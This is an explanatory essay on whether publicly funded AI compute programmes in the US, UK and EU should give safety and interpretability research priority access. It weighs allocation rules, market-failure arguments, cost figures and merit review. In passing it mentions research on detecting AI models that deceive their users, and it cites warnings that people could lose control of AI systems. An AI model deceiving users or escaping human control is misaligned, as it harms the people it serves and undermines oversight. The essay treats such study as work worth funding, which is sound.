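# Does the case for publicly funded AI compute depend on giving safety research priority access?

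## Public AI compute and the ways it is shared out

Public compute is processing power that a government pays for, or gathers from donors, and then gives or rents to users it selects. In AI, "compute" mostly means graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that suit the arithmetic inside AI models. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and India all run public compute programmes. Demand tends to exceed supply, so officials have to decide who goes first. Some people think that research on making AI safe and understanding how it works should get priority access, and that the spending is hard to defend otherwise. Others think that ordinary science or the growth of national industry is enough to justify it.

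"Public" here means publicly funded. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) uses the term loosely for any initiative that spends government funds to give particular groups access to compute. A government can build general-purpose supercomputers, build machines specifically for AI, link many smaller facilities, or hand out vouchers for commercial cloud services. Some campaigners set a stricter test. The Mozilla Foundation, for instance, wants "public AI" to give priority to uses that commercial incentives neglect, which would favor some uses over others even without a preference for safety research.

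### What a GPU hour buys

Programmes usually award compute in GPU hours, each equal to one chip used for one hour. Isambard-AI, the most powerful public machine in the UK, has 5,448 chips, so it can provide about 130,000 GPU hours a day. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, offers entry-level awards on it of up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, under the rules in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The maximum award would use the whole machine for just under two hours, or four or five chips continuously for three months.

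The amount of computing time needed varies widely between uses. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, give the example of a university class in which 150 students each use a chip for ten hours a week over two weeks, for a total of 3,000 GPU hours. Swiss researchers trained an open language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, on a public supercomputer with 10,752 chips (Lemke and Schneider, *The European Union's AI Factories*, 2025). An award of 10,000 GPU hours would cover less than an hour of that whole supercomputer's time.

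The chip-hour is a crude unit because a new chip does far more work in an hour than one several generations old, and public programmes own both. Ten thousand chips for one hour also count the same as one chip for ten thousand hours, but a very large model won't fit on one chip.

Training a model and running it require different access to computing hardware. Training adjusts a model's parameters repeatedly until its outputs fit the training data. For a large model, thousands of chips work on a single job for weeks and constantly exchange results, so the developer needs a large block of one machine all at once. Running a finished model doesn't change its parameters. A single query may need only a few chips, and separate queries can go to separate machines, although *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) points out that extra compute at this stage helps models with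 hard problems in mathematics and programming.

Studying models can involve running them, training them, or both. A researcher who tests behaviour may run a model thousands of times and score the answers. If a company owns the model, the researcher may be able to pay for access over the internet instead of using their own chips. Interpretability research, which examines a trained model's internal workings to explain how it produces its outputs, requires a copy of the parameters and enough chips to run the model while recording its internal activity. Researchers who study why models learn what they do may train dozens of small models that differ in one respect. Research on safety and on how models work can therefore need a great deal of compute or hardly any, so a rule favouring it does not by itself determine how many GPU hours it will use.

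### Why governments started buying

Governments have long bought supercomputers. Davies and Vipra trace the first ones largely to American defence money, and US national laboratories later used theirs for work ranging from climate modelling to simulating nuclear weapons. Training the most capable AI models now takes so many chips that the large experiments have moved into companies. Nagar and Eaves attribute this to the price of chips, which specialised supply chains and heavy demand keep very high. Universities cannot afford to buy enough chips for an up-to-date cluster or to rent large numbers from commercial data centres. According to Lemke and Schneider, Colossus, the supercomputer of the AI company xAI, has 200,000 AI chips, nearly 37 times as many as Isambard-AI.

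Nagar and Eaves use the economics of public goods to argue that the state should provide compute. A public good, such as a published scientific result, is something nobody can be kept from using, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Its producer captures little of its value, so markets supply too little of it and governments subsidize it. Nagar and Eaves argue that compute has become an input to research and that university budgets cannot cover it.

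This argument applies to research on any subject, provided the researchers publish. It covers a new way to find drug candidates as well as a new way to detect a model deceiving its users. A sceptic could accept the argument and still ask why the subsidy should come as compute instead of grants.

Officials also want to help domestic firms compete. This aim fits a little awkwardly with the public-goods argument, since a firm normally keeps what it makes. Davies and Vipra see a possible tension between national competitiveness and a wider range of public-interest uses, though they add that those uses might also help competitiveness. Nagar and Eaves leave open whether public compute should go only to creators of public goods, and expect Europe's programme to be instructive.

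### The main programmes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it as a lasting service. Federal agencies contribute time on existing supercomputers and companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate cloud credits, so NAIRR has no single machine. Nagar and Eaves put its total capacity at roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The federally supported machines that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 held 1,360 chips of about that class, plus many older ones. Three corporate clouds, including Nvidia's and Amazon's, were paused at the time. Researchers, teachers and students at US institutions use NAIRR, and the NSF counts more than 800 research projects so far.

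The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the British equivalent. The UK government owns the programme and runs it with UKRI, the universities of Bristol and Cambridge, and several chip and computer makers. Its machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Zenith replaced an older computer, Dawn, which according to Cambridge University Hospitals had supported more than 350 research projects. The government expects to have invested over £350 million in the two clusters by 2030, and it has promised to expand AIRR's capacity at least twentyfold by then. Researchers from universities, companies and other UK organisations can apply to use it.

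The European Union's AI Factories are supercomputers that come with training, data and support staff. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which the European Commission governs with 35 states and three private members, oversees them. The European Commission counts 19 factories in 16 member states, and EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 13 "antennas", which give national AI communities remote access. The largest factories should have around 25,000 advanced chips each. Small firms, start-ups and researchers use the factories free of charge.

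### Rules for handing out the hours

The simplest way to share out public AI compute is first come, first served. Under EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, small firms that already know how to use a supercomputer can get up to 50,000 GPU hours this way, with approval in four working days. Most other allocation rules exist because someone thought this method would give compute to the wrong users.

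Under merit review, experts judge proposals and the best ones receive compute. NAIRR applicants write up to three pages, at least two reviewers read them, and a committee with a member from every resource provider matches the successful projects to machines. The reviewers consider whether the method is feasible, whether the team can start soon and whether it needs the compute. They also consider how well the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, so a review that looks like a neutral test of quality can favor some topics over others.

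Eligibility limits exclude whole classes of applicants before anyone reads a proposal. For example, the Rapid Access route in the UK government's *AI Research Resource* is open only to small and medium-sized organisations registered in the UK.

Priority access means any rule that gives one class of project compute before others, or in preference to them. Its mildest form is usually the thematic call, an invitation to apply that names favoured subjects. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered up to 8 million GPU hours, about two months of Isambard-AI's entire output. It named six areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety was not among them, whereas the NAIRR Pilot had built its first call around "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI".

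Under ranking priority, favoured projects move up the queue when demand exceeds supply. On AIRR's Gateway route, which offers the 10,000-hour awards, officials favour first-time AIRR users when they divide hours among the best-rated applications. A rule like this doesn't affect other users while chips sit idle, but it can set them back considerably when the machine is full. Officials can also apply priority after an award, because the terms of the open access call let them pause a project's access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements".

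A set-aside is a minimum share of compute that must go to a favoured class of project. The closest large example is based on geography. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* puts the share of each supercomputer's time that the joint undertaking manages at between 35% and 50%, and users from across Europe compete for it whichever country hosts the machine. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) sets ceilings instead, allotting "up to 30%" of the European share to industrial innovation and "up to 25%" to AI for science, so an official could give either group nothing and still comply. A set-aside prevents this, but hours may go to waste, or to poor projects, if too few good applications arrive from the favoured group.

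With a dedicated track, a government gives capacity to one body, which then decides how to use it. Suppose a ministry gives its own safety institute a tenth of a supercomputer and lets the staff choose the experiments. Outside researchers never compete for that tenth, and may never learn what they lost. The UK's Sovereign AI compute offer is somewhat similar, in that small and medium-sized firms could apply through it or through the open access call, but not both. However, a separate application route still falls short of giving one body control of the capacity.

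AIRR allocates compute hours by partial lottery. After review, its officials sort applications into three tiers. Top-tier projects receive hours first, by random draw if there aren't enough hours for all of them. Any remaining hours go to middle-tier projects in the same way, and bottom-tier projects get none. Supporters of partial lotteries usually argue that reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but are poor at ranking the strong ones.

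Fees sort applicants by willingness to pay. LUMI, the AI Factory in Finland, is free for small AI firms, and other industrial users can pay for what they use. AIRR charges no fee, but businesses must fund part of their projects. On its Gateway route, compute may make up at most 70% of a small firm's eligible costs for industrial research and 50% of a large firm's.

In practice, officials combine these rules. A company applying for one award through the Gateway route faces an eligibility limit, a light merit review, a priority for newcomers, the cost-sharing requirement, and possibly a lottery. With so many rules in effect, it may be hard to tell whether a government's decision to add or drop a safety priority caused a change in the mix of projects on a machine.

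### What "depends" can mean

The claim that the case for public compute depends on giving safety research priority could be about justification, harm, or politics. People can agree on one of these and disagree on the others.

Publicly funded AI compute is justified without priority access for safety research if its benefits would still exceed its cost, including the value of whatever else the government could have done with the money. Suppose a programme costs £100 million. If it would produce research worth £120 million without priority and £140 million with it, priority strengthens the case but isn't necessary. If the research would be worth only £80 million without priority and £110 million with it, priority is necessary. If it would be worth £120 million without priority and £110 million with it, because the rule turned away better projects, priority weakens a sound case.

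Nobody can measure the value of research this precisely, but the arithmetic shows how much more support the strong claim needs. Evidence that safety research is valuable, even unusually valuable, supports the view that giving it priority would improve a programme. To show that priority is necessary, advocates must also show that all the other work on the machine, including the cancer studies and fusion models, would be worth less than it cost.

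Another worry is that compute without a safety priority might make AI riskier, chiefly through commercial-style training, which means building a capable model or product as a company would, whoever does it. One could count this as another harm in the sum above, but some people would rather treat it as a limit, so that no amount of good science makes up for a serious increase in danger. Public machines probably add little to the general pace of AI development, which weakens the worry somewhat. Going by the number of chips, Colossus could supply the 8 million GPU hours of the UK's open access call in less than two days. This is less reassuring about specialised models that are dangerous in their own right and need little compute to train. Even for those, priority for safety research may not be the right remedy, because a government that fears a particular use can forbid it with an eligibility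 limit and leave the rest of the queue unchanged.

The political claim is that legislators would not pay for public compute without a safety priority. This is a separate question from whether the programme is worth funding, because legislatures reject good projects and fund bad ones. The relevant evidence is in bills, budgets and votes, and has little to do with the quality of the research. A safety clause could help by winning over a few hesitant members, but the programme would depend on it only if the funding would have failed without their votes. The same clause might also lose the votes of members who want the chips for local universities and firms.

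## The view that safety and understanding research should come first

The case for putting safety research first starts from the same economics of public goods that Nagar and Eaves use to defend public compute in general. It adds some claims about what AI companies will and won't pay for. "Safety research" here covers work on testing AI systems, preventing harmful behaviour and making systems do what people intend. "Understanding research" is interpretability together with foundational work on why AI models learn and behave as they do. In full, the argument goes like this:

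1. Governments should spend public money on things that markets supply too little of.
2. Safety and understanding research benefits everyone, so a firm that pays for it captures only part of its value, and firms do too little of it.
3. Firms cannot provide independent scrutiny of their own products.
4. Firms already spend enormous sums on building models, so public compute for ordinary model-building mostly duplicates private spending.
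5. Public compute therefore earns its cost chiefly through safety and understanding research.

Advocates tend to defend one or two of these premises and then ask for something milder than the conclusion.

### What firms leave undone

When a US task force planning NAIRR asked for comments, Dakota Cary wrote *RFI Response* (2021) for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He argued that NAIRR had no power to change market incentives and would do the most good by helping "actors that the market does not adequately support". He listed three neglected areas: research done without regard to commercial payoff; research into the safety, security, privacy and equity of AI systems; and help for underserved communities of developers.

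Safety is on that list, but Cary did not put it first. His top priority was entrepreneurs and start-ups, who need compute and data to build a working concept before anyone will invest. Next came staff to clean and publish government data. He deliberately left academics off because he expected those with research grants to buy compute on the same platform once it existed. An argument based on the gap in the market can therefore lead to favouring small companies, unless there is some further reason to think that firms neglect safety research in particular.

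Part of the reason is that a company that published a way to detect deceptive models would be giving it to its rivals for free. Competition adds to the problem. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, says a developer that spent enough on security to keep out state-backed hackers would risk falling behind, which it calls "a clear market failure". CSET similarly warned the US standards agency that the rush to market could lead companies to neglect safety standards.

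*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) estimates that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. That share is small, but the count leaves out research that companies keep private, and nobody knows what the right share would be.

Firms have some selfish reasons to fund this research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pointed out that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, because developers cannot fully set limits on a model's errors. In mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, opacity can rule a model out. Companies therefore have good reason to fund research that makes a product more reliable, but much less reason to fund research that might show a product should stay off the market or that mainly protects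 people who aren't customers.

### Scrutiny from outside

A company could in principle fix underinvestment by spending more, but that wouldn't make its checks independent, because the people doing them would still work for the company. The Center for AI Policy argued in *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) that companies have the resources to make AI explainable but their incentives push them towards "shiny products", while universities have the right incentives but often lack the chips. IFP adds that AI laboratories tend to publicise benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) that make their own models look good.

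Public compute provides only some of the independence this argument calls for. According to the Center for AI Policy, NAIRR began with $30 million of federal money, $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft, $30 million in support from Nvidia and up to $1 million in model credits from OpenAI. Researchers who use donated credits to find fault with the donor's products may reasonably worry about losing future donations. Governments that want independent scrutiny would do better to own the machines or pay for the cloud time themselves.

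Outside researchers also need a model to examine. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, complained that work on the internals of "reasoning" models, which deduce an answer through a long internal monologue, had centred on China's DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had not let outsiders see its models' internal calculations, and more chips would not have changed that. In its *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked the NAIRR task force to let researchers spend their compute budgets on using finished models over the internet, which would be a partial remedy.

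### Model-building that companies would do anyway

*Securing America's AI Future* (2025), a submission from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an estimate that US firms invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024. A government that adds to this kind of spending may get very little for its money.

In *Compute for Good*, Bas and Acelas (2024) argued that Europe's public supercomputers could not help European companies train leading models. The biggest American clusters were already several times as powerful as Jupiter, then Europe's most advanced planned machine. No company was likely to get enough of a shared supercomputer for long enough to train such a model. The strongest European developers had also gone elsewhere: Mistral AI was using Microsoft's cloud, and Aleph Alpha had built a data centre with Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Bas and Acelas concluded that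 public machines should fill the gaps that leading companies leave.

A formal model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives another reason to doubt subsidies for commercial AI. The Beijing city government gives firms that provide large-model services 100 million yuan a year in compute subsidies. In the model, subsidies of this kind benefit consumers, but the gain justifies the public expense only if the cost of compute plus twice the cost of preparing data is below a threshold. Governments often subsidize compute because chips are expensive, but that is when the subsidy is least likely to be worth the expense. The model includes only consumers' gains, so it has little bearing on compute for scientists.

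Some model-building does fill a gap. Bas and Acelas mention Poro 34B, an open language model trained on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland. It performed better in Finnish than every other open model then available, and large American companies have little commercial reason to focus on that language. Duplication is therefore a poor objection to funding models that no company plans to build, though it is a good objection to funding another general-purpose chatbot.

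### Shares, ranks and separate machines

In the best-known demand for a fixed share, Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, an amount they described as comparable to spending on capabilities. Their list of topics includes reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled attacks as well as interpretability. They also observed that these problems can't be solved simply by using more compute to train bigger models, so a third of the budget need not mean a third of the GPU hours. The proposal leaves up to two-thirds of the money for other AI research, which suggests that they didn't consider that research unjustified.

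*How to pace the US frontier*, published in 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes an option that would require each leading US developer to devote a minimum fraction of its own compute, for example 25%, to published safety research, or donate it to safety nonprofits. The donated compute would be rather like public compute, but at no cost to the taxpayer.

The Center for AI Policy came closer to asking that such research rank above other work. It wanted the government to name explainability research a priority and to make NAIRR permanent and fully funded, but it didn't make either a condition of the other. The CREATE AI Act, a bill to put NAIRR into law, has its own priority clause.

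Bau and colleagues wanted the NSF and the departments of energy and defence to build a separate computing facility for interpretability research, with priority for work on the internals of the most advanced models. Their main reason was to secure American dominance in AI, because they thought whoever could understand the models would dominate. They also had a stake in the outcome, since Bau directs a public project that provides access to models' internals and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Goodfire's existence suggests that firms can capture some of the value of this research after all.

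Bas and Acelas proposed a dedicated compute fund for the European Commission's AI Office, which would use some of it in-house and pass most of it on to academics and outside evaluators of advanced models. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) proposed shared testbeds of AI hardware for the narrower purpose of helping researchers develop technology to verify what AI developers are doing with their chips.

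Other groups that care about safety have asked for money and people. FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends investment in research, agreements between experts and government laboratories, and a preference for interpretable AI in federal purchasing. IAPS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* favours fast grants, a research consortium and fellowships. CNAS wants federal money for interpretability and a larger NAIRR for universities, small companies and independent researchers in general. According to *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS AF) has joined a campaign, led by two US senators, to make American science ten times faster by 2030. CAIS AF probably would not have joined if it considered general scientific compute a waste without a safety quota.

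### Could compute without a safety priority do harm?

A stronger version of the view holds that unprioritised compute is dangerous as well as poor value. It draws on "differential technological development", the idea that society can reduce risk by developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, applied this idea to compute, which officials can measure and withhold more easily than data or algorithms. They welcomed broad programmes for nonprofit researchers, but thought targeted ones might work better for a government that wants particular technologies. They presented this as an option, not a recommendation, and disagreed widely over which options were desirable. Their protective technologies also include defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, so putting safety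 first in their sense covers much more than research on AI models.

If the order of inventions matters, public compute that speeds up all AI research could bring the dangers forward too. AI governance experts told the UK's *Future of compute review* that progress that relies on heavy computing was particularly likely to increase systemic risks. Faster AI progress is also an official aim. The UK government calls public compute crucial to "the acceleration of AI innovation" in *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, and the entry for NAIRR in OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* (2026) lists accelerating AI first among its goals.

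Compared with a machine like Colossus, public systems are too small to speed up AI development much directly. The NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, would give NAIRR one million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, an eighth of what the UK's open access call offered.

A million hours could still help safety research even if it is too little to speed up capabilities, because companies devote less compute to safety to begin with. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and the rest into serving customers. With that split, enough public compute to increase the safety total by 1% would increase the capability total by only 0.1%. The split is an assumption, but any laboratory that uses much more compute for capabilities than for safety gives a similar result.

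Small amounts of compute can also produce ideas that advance AI capabilities. Sastry and colleagues note that inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took no more data or compute than researchers already had. If an academic develops a better training method on a public machine and publishes it, every company with 100,000 chips can use it. Giving safety research priority would not remove this risk, since safety research also produces methods that improve capabilities. In a forecast, the AI Futures Project assumed that a company devoting 25% of its compute to published safety research would advance capabilities as much as by putting another 5% directly into capability research.

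Who gets the compute may matter as much as what they study. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who race to build a dangerous technology and choose how much to spend on safety. When the developers are alike, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if spending raises performance faster than it raises safety. In that case, subsidising everyone would make the race less safe. Subsidising a developer who is much more safety-conscious than the others typically helps, but subsidising one who is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases the danger. A government could therefore make the race less safe by giving compute to start-ups that promise to be a little more careful. University researchers mostly aren't in such a race, so this concern applies more to large industrial programmes than to NAIRR.

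### What companies already spend on safety

A sceptic can accept that markets undersupply safety research and still doubt that public machines would add much to what companies do. If xAI devoted 5% of Colossus to safety, the proportion in Gan's model, that would be 10,000 chips, nearly twice as many as Isambard-AI has. Gan also notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had then secured, over four years, to controlling AI more capable than people. The pledge doesn't show how much compute OpenAI actually used for this, but even part of the promised amount could exceed what a public programme might set aside.

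Advocates can reply that the quantity doesn't matter if companies choose the questions and decide which answers to release. CNAS wants federal support for research that lacks "commercial incentives for prioritization or publication", and a firm may well do research without publishing it. Companies used to be more open. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which includes text from the report by Fist and colleagues, says that OpenAI published detailed information on the design, training and data of its GPT-3 model in 2020.

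This is a good reply, but it supports less than priority across a whole programme. To check a company's claims, outsiders need reliable access to enough compute to repeat the important experiments. A modest set-aside or a dedicated track could provide that while everyone else competed for the remaining hours on equal terms. Governments can also require companies to disclose unpublished work, as Fist and colleagues recommend for the risks of automating AI research. But the AI Futures Project points out that if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the results less useful.

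### Other research that markets neglect

The market-failure argument, like the general case for public compute, covers neglected work on any subject. Sastry and colleagues list climate, agriculture, energy, public health and education as areas where a government might want to support AI, and IFP argues for public support for AI in science on similar grounds. A scientist with a new method for predicting crop disease could accept the premises about markets, scrutiny and duplication and still ask why an interpretability researcher should get access first.

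One answer is that more is at stake in safety. Bengio and colleagues think people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems, with extinction among the possible results, and that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Anyone who agrees has a strong reason to put safety first, but that reason rests on a judgement about danger, which doesn't follow from the premises about markets. The size of the benefit depends on that judgement too. In Gan's model, moving a laboratory's compute from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% under very pessimistic starting assumptions, and from 25% to 14% under less pessimistic ones. Someone who puts the danger near zero would expect hardly any gain.

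Another answer is that other fields need understanding research before they can make full use of AI. Bau and colleagues report that researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing system, and taught them to grandmasters. Others are studying the internals of Evo 2, a biology model, for new insights into genomics. This work might help a biologist enough to make up for a longer wait for compute, but that is a reason to fund it as good science, in competition with other good science.

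The premises about markets do support giving priority to neglected research in general. For each proposal, officials could ask whether a company would pay for the work anyway and whether the results will be public. They would then rank a study of hidden deception in AI models, or a model of a rare disease, above another commercial chatbot. They would also have to rank some safety research low, such as a project to stop a customer-service chatbot from inventing refund policies. That project is safety research on most definitions, but the companies that sell such chatbots have a strong incentive to pay for it.

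## The view that scientific merit should decide, whatever the topic

People who hold this view are concerned first with researchers who cannot get chips, and only then with what those researchers would study. They think public compute exists to close the gap between a few rich companies and everyone else, and that reviewers should pick the best projects in any field. A safety proposal would be judged by the same standard as one about earthquakes.

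### The access gap

In early 2020 Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, asked the US government to study a national research cloud. Twenty-two of the country's top 30 computer science universities backed the idea. Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) gave the example of Meena, a chatbot that cost Google nearly $1.5 million in computing to train. Ho, King and colleagues (2021) then drew up a blueprint in *Building a National AI Research Resource*. Ho, a law professor, told Stanford HAI that his team saw a need to "rebalance AI research for long-term, academic, and non-commercial research", which describes a kind of researcher and a motive but doesn't specify a topic.

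Congress meanwhile set up the NAIRR Task Force, with 12 members from government, universities and private organisations. One was Fei-Fei Li, the HAI co-director who had helped to start the campaign. Their plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost of NAIRR at $2.6 billion over six years. The members argued that large firms, rich universities and national laboratories held most of the compute and data, which drew talented people out of universities and narrowed the range of ideas. Private investment in AI more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new AI companies fell.

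Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* compares the 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 with the about 27,000 older-generation chips in Summit, one of the fastest supercomputers open to academics.

NAIRR would not have closed a gap of that size. The Task Force expected that, at full capacity, it could give 150,000 people 1,000 hours each on a machine with four GPUs, or serve half as many people plus 120 teams a year working at the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3. On those figures, one GPT-3-sized project takes as much computing time as 625 ordinary users. Choosing by scientific merit doesn't settle whether to fund one such project or that many ordinary users.

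The gap also doesn't show that closing it is worth the money, because that depends on the value of the work the excluded researchers would do. The Task Force based its budget on expected numbers of users and the past cost of supercomputers. It left the benefits for an outside evaluator to measure later, by comparing results with what would have happened without NAIRR. So in 2023, the case for the spending was a forecast of what broad access would produce.

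### What broad access might produce

This view rests partly on the forecast that useful results are hard to predict. A call for proposals limited to named themes excludes work its drafters didn't think of. The Task Force expected wider access to lead to ideas "that would not otherwise materialize", and it listed AI safety among the areas that would gain. It also wanted NAIRR's managers to reserve 5–10% of resources for urgent or unusual needs, as research managers had done for Covid-19. Davies and Vipra similarly think general-purpose hardware lets a government shift towards or away from AI, which is useful while nobody knows how much language models will help science.

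This is a good argument against a narrow theme, but a weaker one against a modest set-aside for safety, which would leave most of the machine open to any topic. It also counts against merit review, because reviewers who can't foresee results can't reliably pick the best projects. *Peer review in context* describes an experiment in which new reviewers assessed 150 proposals that scientists had sent to the NSF. Whether a proposal won funding often depended on which reviewers happened to get it. Anyone who accepts that results are unpredictable should probably support something like AIRR's partial lottery.

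Public compute has a benefit even when the research comes to nothing, because students who learn to train and test models on it keep the skill. The Task Force counted only 442 people in North America who finished computing doctorates in 2020 with a specialism in AI. City Journal's *NAIRR's Overreach and Opportunity* goes further, arguing that the pilot spread meagre resources too thinly and should be limited to education and talent development.

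Teaching needs very little compute, though. The Task Force estimated that about $1,000 of computer time and storage would cover a class for a semester, so a safety priority that applied only to large awards would hardly affect teaching. Brookings adds that chips won't fix the skills shortage, because many smaller universities lack the researchers and technical staff to use them. Training is therefore a decent reason to run a programme, but it is a weak argument against giving safety research priority.

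Supporters also expect wide participation to bring scrutiny of AI, even from research that isn't labelled as safety work. If thousands of people can run models and take them apart, some of them will find faults. The Task Force wanted scientific societies, philanthropies and groups concerned with civil rights to be able to use NAIRR to study AI's effects. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* tells applicants that all project results "must be open and publishable", so outsiders can at least check the work. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the AI research institute Ai2, called open access critical to AI "that we can understand and trust" in a statement that the Regenstrief Institute published when the pilot began. Ai2 was contributing its own research to the pilot, so Farhadi was not a neutral judge.

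Davies and Vipra give a more persuasive reason. When universities lack compute, ambitious researchers leave for companies, so fewer people outside those companies can assess them.

Broad access allows scrutiny but doesn't require it, and a biologist with 10,000 GPU hours will study proteins. Donors can also restrict what gets studied. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program* (2024) that companies offering free access to their models often specify which researchers or what research they will support. To check whether scrutiny was happening, the Task Force suggested counting the tools for trustworthy AI that researchers built on NAIRR and tracking the share of AI publications on ethics, trustworthiness and social effects. If those numbers stayed low after several years of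 open access, this part of the forecast would look wrong.

### Merit with exceptions

Hardly anyone who defends broad access wants merit alone to decide who gets compute. The Task Force proposed putting academic researchers first, "with particular attention to underserved communities", and giving larger companies only limited access, for research in the public interest. Brookings was unhappy with the pilot's first round, which made 35 awards from more than 150 proposals. A tight deadline helped large research universities win a considerable proportion of the awards. Brookings wanted the pilot to reserve compute for smaller institutions, give every applicant a minimum if possible, and prefer proposals from partnerships between universities.

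These are a set-aside and a ranking priority, both based on who applies instead of what they study. Someone who accepts them can't object to a safety priority just because it departs from merit. They have to explain why topic is a worse basis than institution. One plausible practical reason is that an official can look up a university's size but needs judgement to decide whether a project is really about safety.

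Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, departs from the merit view in a different way. He wrote *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook* for Interconnects in late 2024, when he expected NAIRR to shut down within weeks for lack of funding. Lambert had used NAIRR credits himself and thought that losing the programme could set academic AI back by months or years. But he disliked the phrase "democratizing AI", because somebody has to turn applicants down. He found that allocating compute at Ai2 meant telling colleagues their work was less valuable, and that the process failed unless managers stated their priorities clearly.

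Lambert, one of NAIRR's keener defenders, did not believe that a panel could simply choose the best work in every field. He put language models first and argued that large models for weather and the hard sciences should wait until the public had insight into the technology behind the AI boom. He wanted public compute to support outside testing of companies' closed models and to show how the best systems work, which comes close to giving priority to research on understanding AI. His list also included help for open-source developers and long-term research that could sustain the AI economy, so he wasn't asking for a safety programme.

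### Safety as a condition on every project

The Task Force dealt with safety differently. It made trustworthy AI one of NAIRR's four goals, alongside innovation, a more diverse workforce and greater research capacity, and it placed duties on all users. They would complete training on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties before getting access, and every year after that. An Ethics Advisory Board would help NAIRR's managers write and publish criteria for judging research proposals on these matters. The managers would also keep a public register of projects, including their data, questions and methods.

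Those duties are mostly about people's rights and personal data. The draft law at the back of the plan called for requirements, a review of applications and audits of research that would also cover the "safety, and trustworthiness" of AI systems users developed on NAIRR. Under that draft, a team building a medical model would have had to satisfy reviewers about the model's safety even if the team had no interest in safety research.

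The Task Force proposed no preference for safety as a topic, although at least one group had asked for something similar. In *NAIRR RFI 2022 Responses* (2023), ACT | The App Association, which represents software developers, wrote that "transparency research should be a priority". The Task Force singled out only environmental research. It wanted managers to promote this research and report the percentage of NAIRR's time that went to it, but set no minimum. Under its plan, federal agencies would allocate a portion of the compute as they saw fit, so an agency that cared about AI safety could have favoured it when allocating that portion.

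The NAIRR Pilot soon departed from this plan. Its first call was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the pilot would consider other work only "secondarily". Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who had co-chaired the Task Force, explained the priority at a hearing, according to the American Institute of Physics.

In its comments to the Task Force, GovAI recommended extra review for applicants who wanted larger amounts of compute, to address risks from the models they might build. The Task Force also proposed closer scrutiny of larger requests, but chiefly to check the quality of the research and whether it needed the computing hours requested. Davies and Vipra suggest that governments explore requirements for responsible practice and safety testing, with advice from regulators, but warn that heavy requirements could deter valuable research.

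Setting conditions on access, such as an ethics review, does not by itself produce more safety research. If a programme supports 1,000 projects that all pass the review, but none studies whether AI models deceive their users, every project has met the condition and the shortage of safety research is as bad as before. Conditions are an alternative to priority access for someone whose main fear is that people will build harmful things on public machines, but they don't address the concern that markets neglect safety research. A programme could easily have both.

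Conditions also need enforcing. With 150,000 users, staff could look closely at only a small fraction of projects, and a yearly training course probably wouldn't stop a careless team. GovAI's approach seems more sensible here because it concentrates reviewers' time on the few projects large enough to worry about.

### How reviewers treat young fields

The most serious objection to the merit view is that review panels may not measure merit properly. A young field has fewer senior people to sit on panels than an established one and less agreement about what good work looks like, and outsiders may mistake an unfamiliar method for a weak one. Safety research could then lose to more conventional projects even when its results would matter more. People who raise this objection can still agree that merit should decide.

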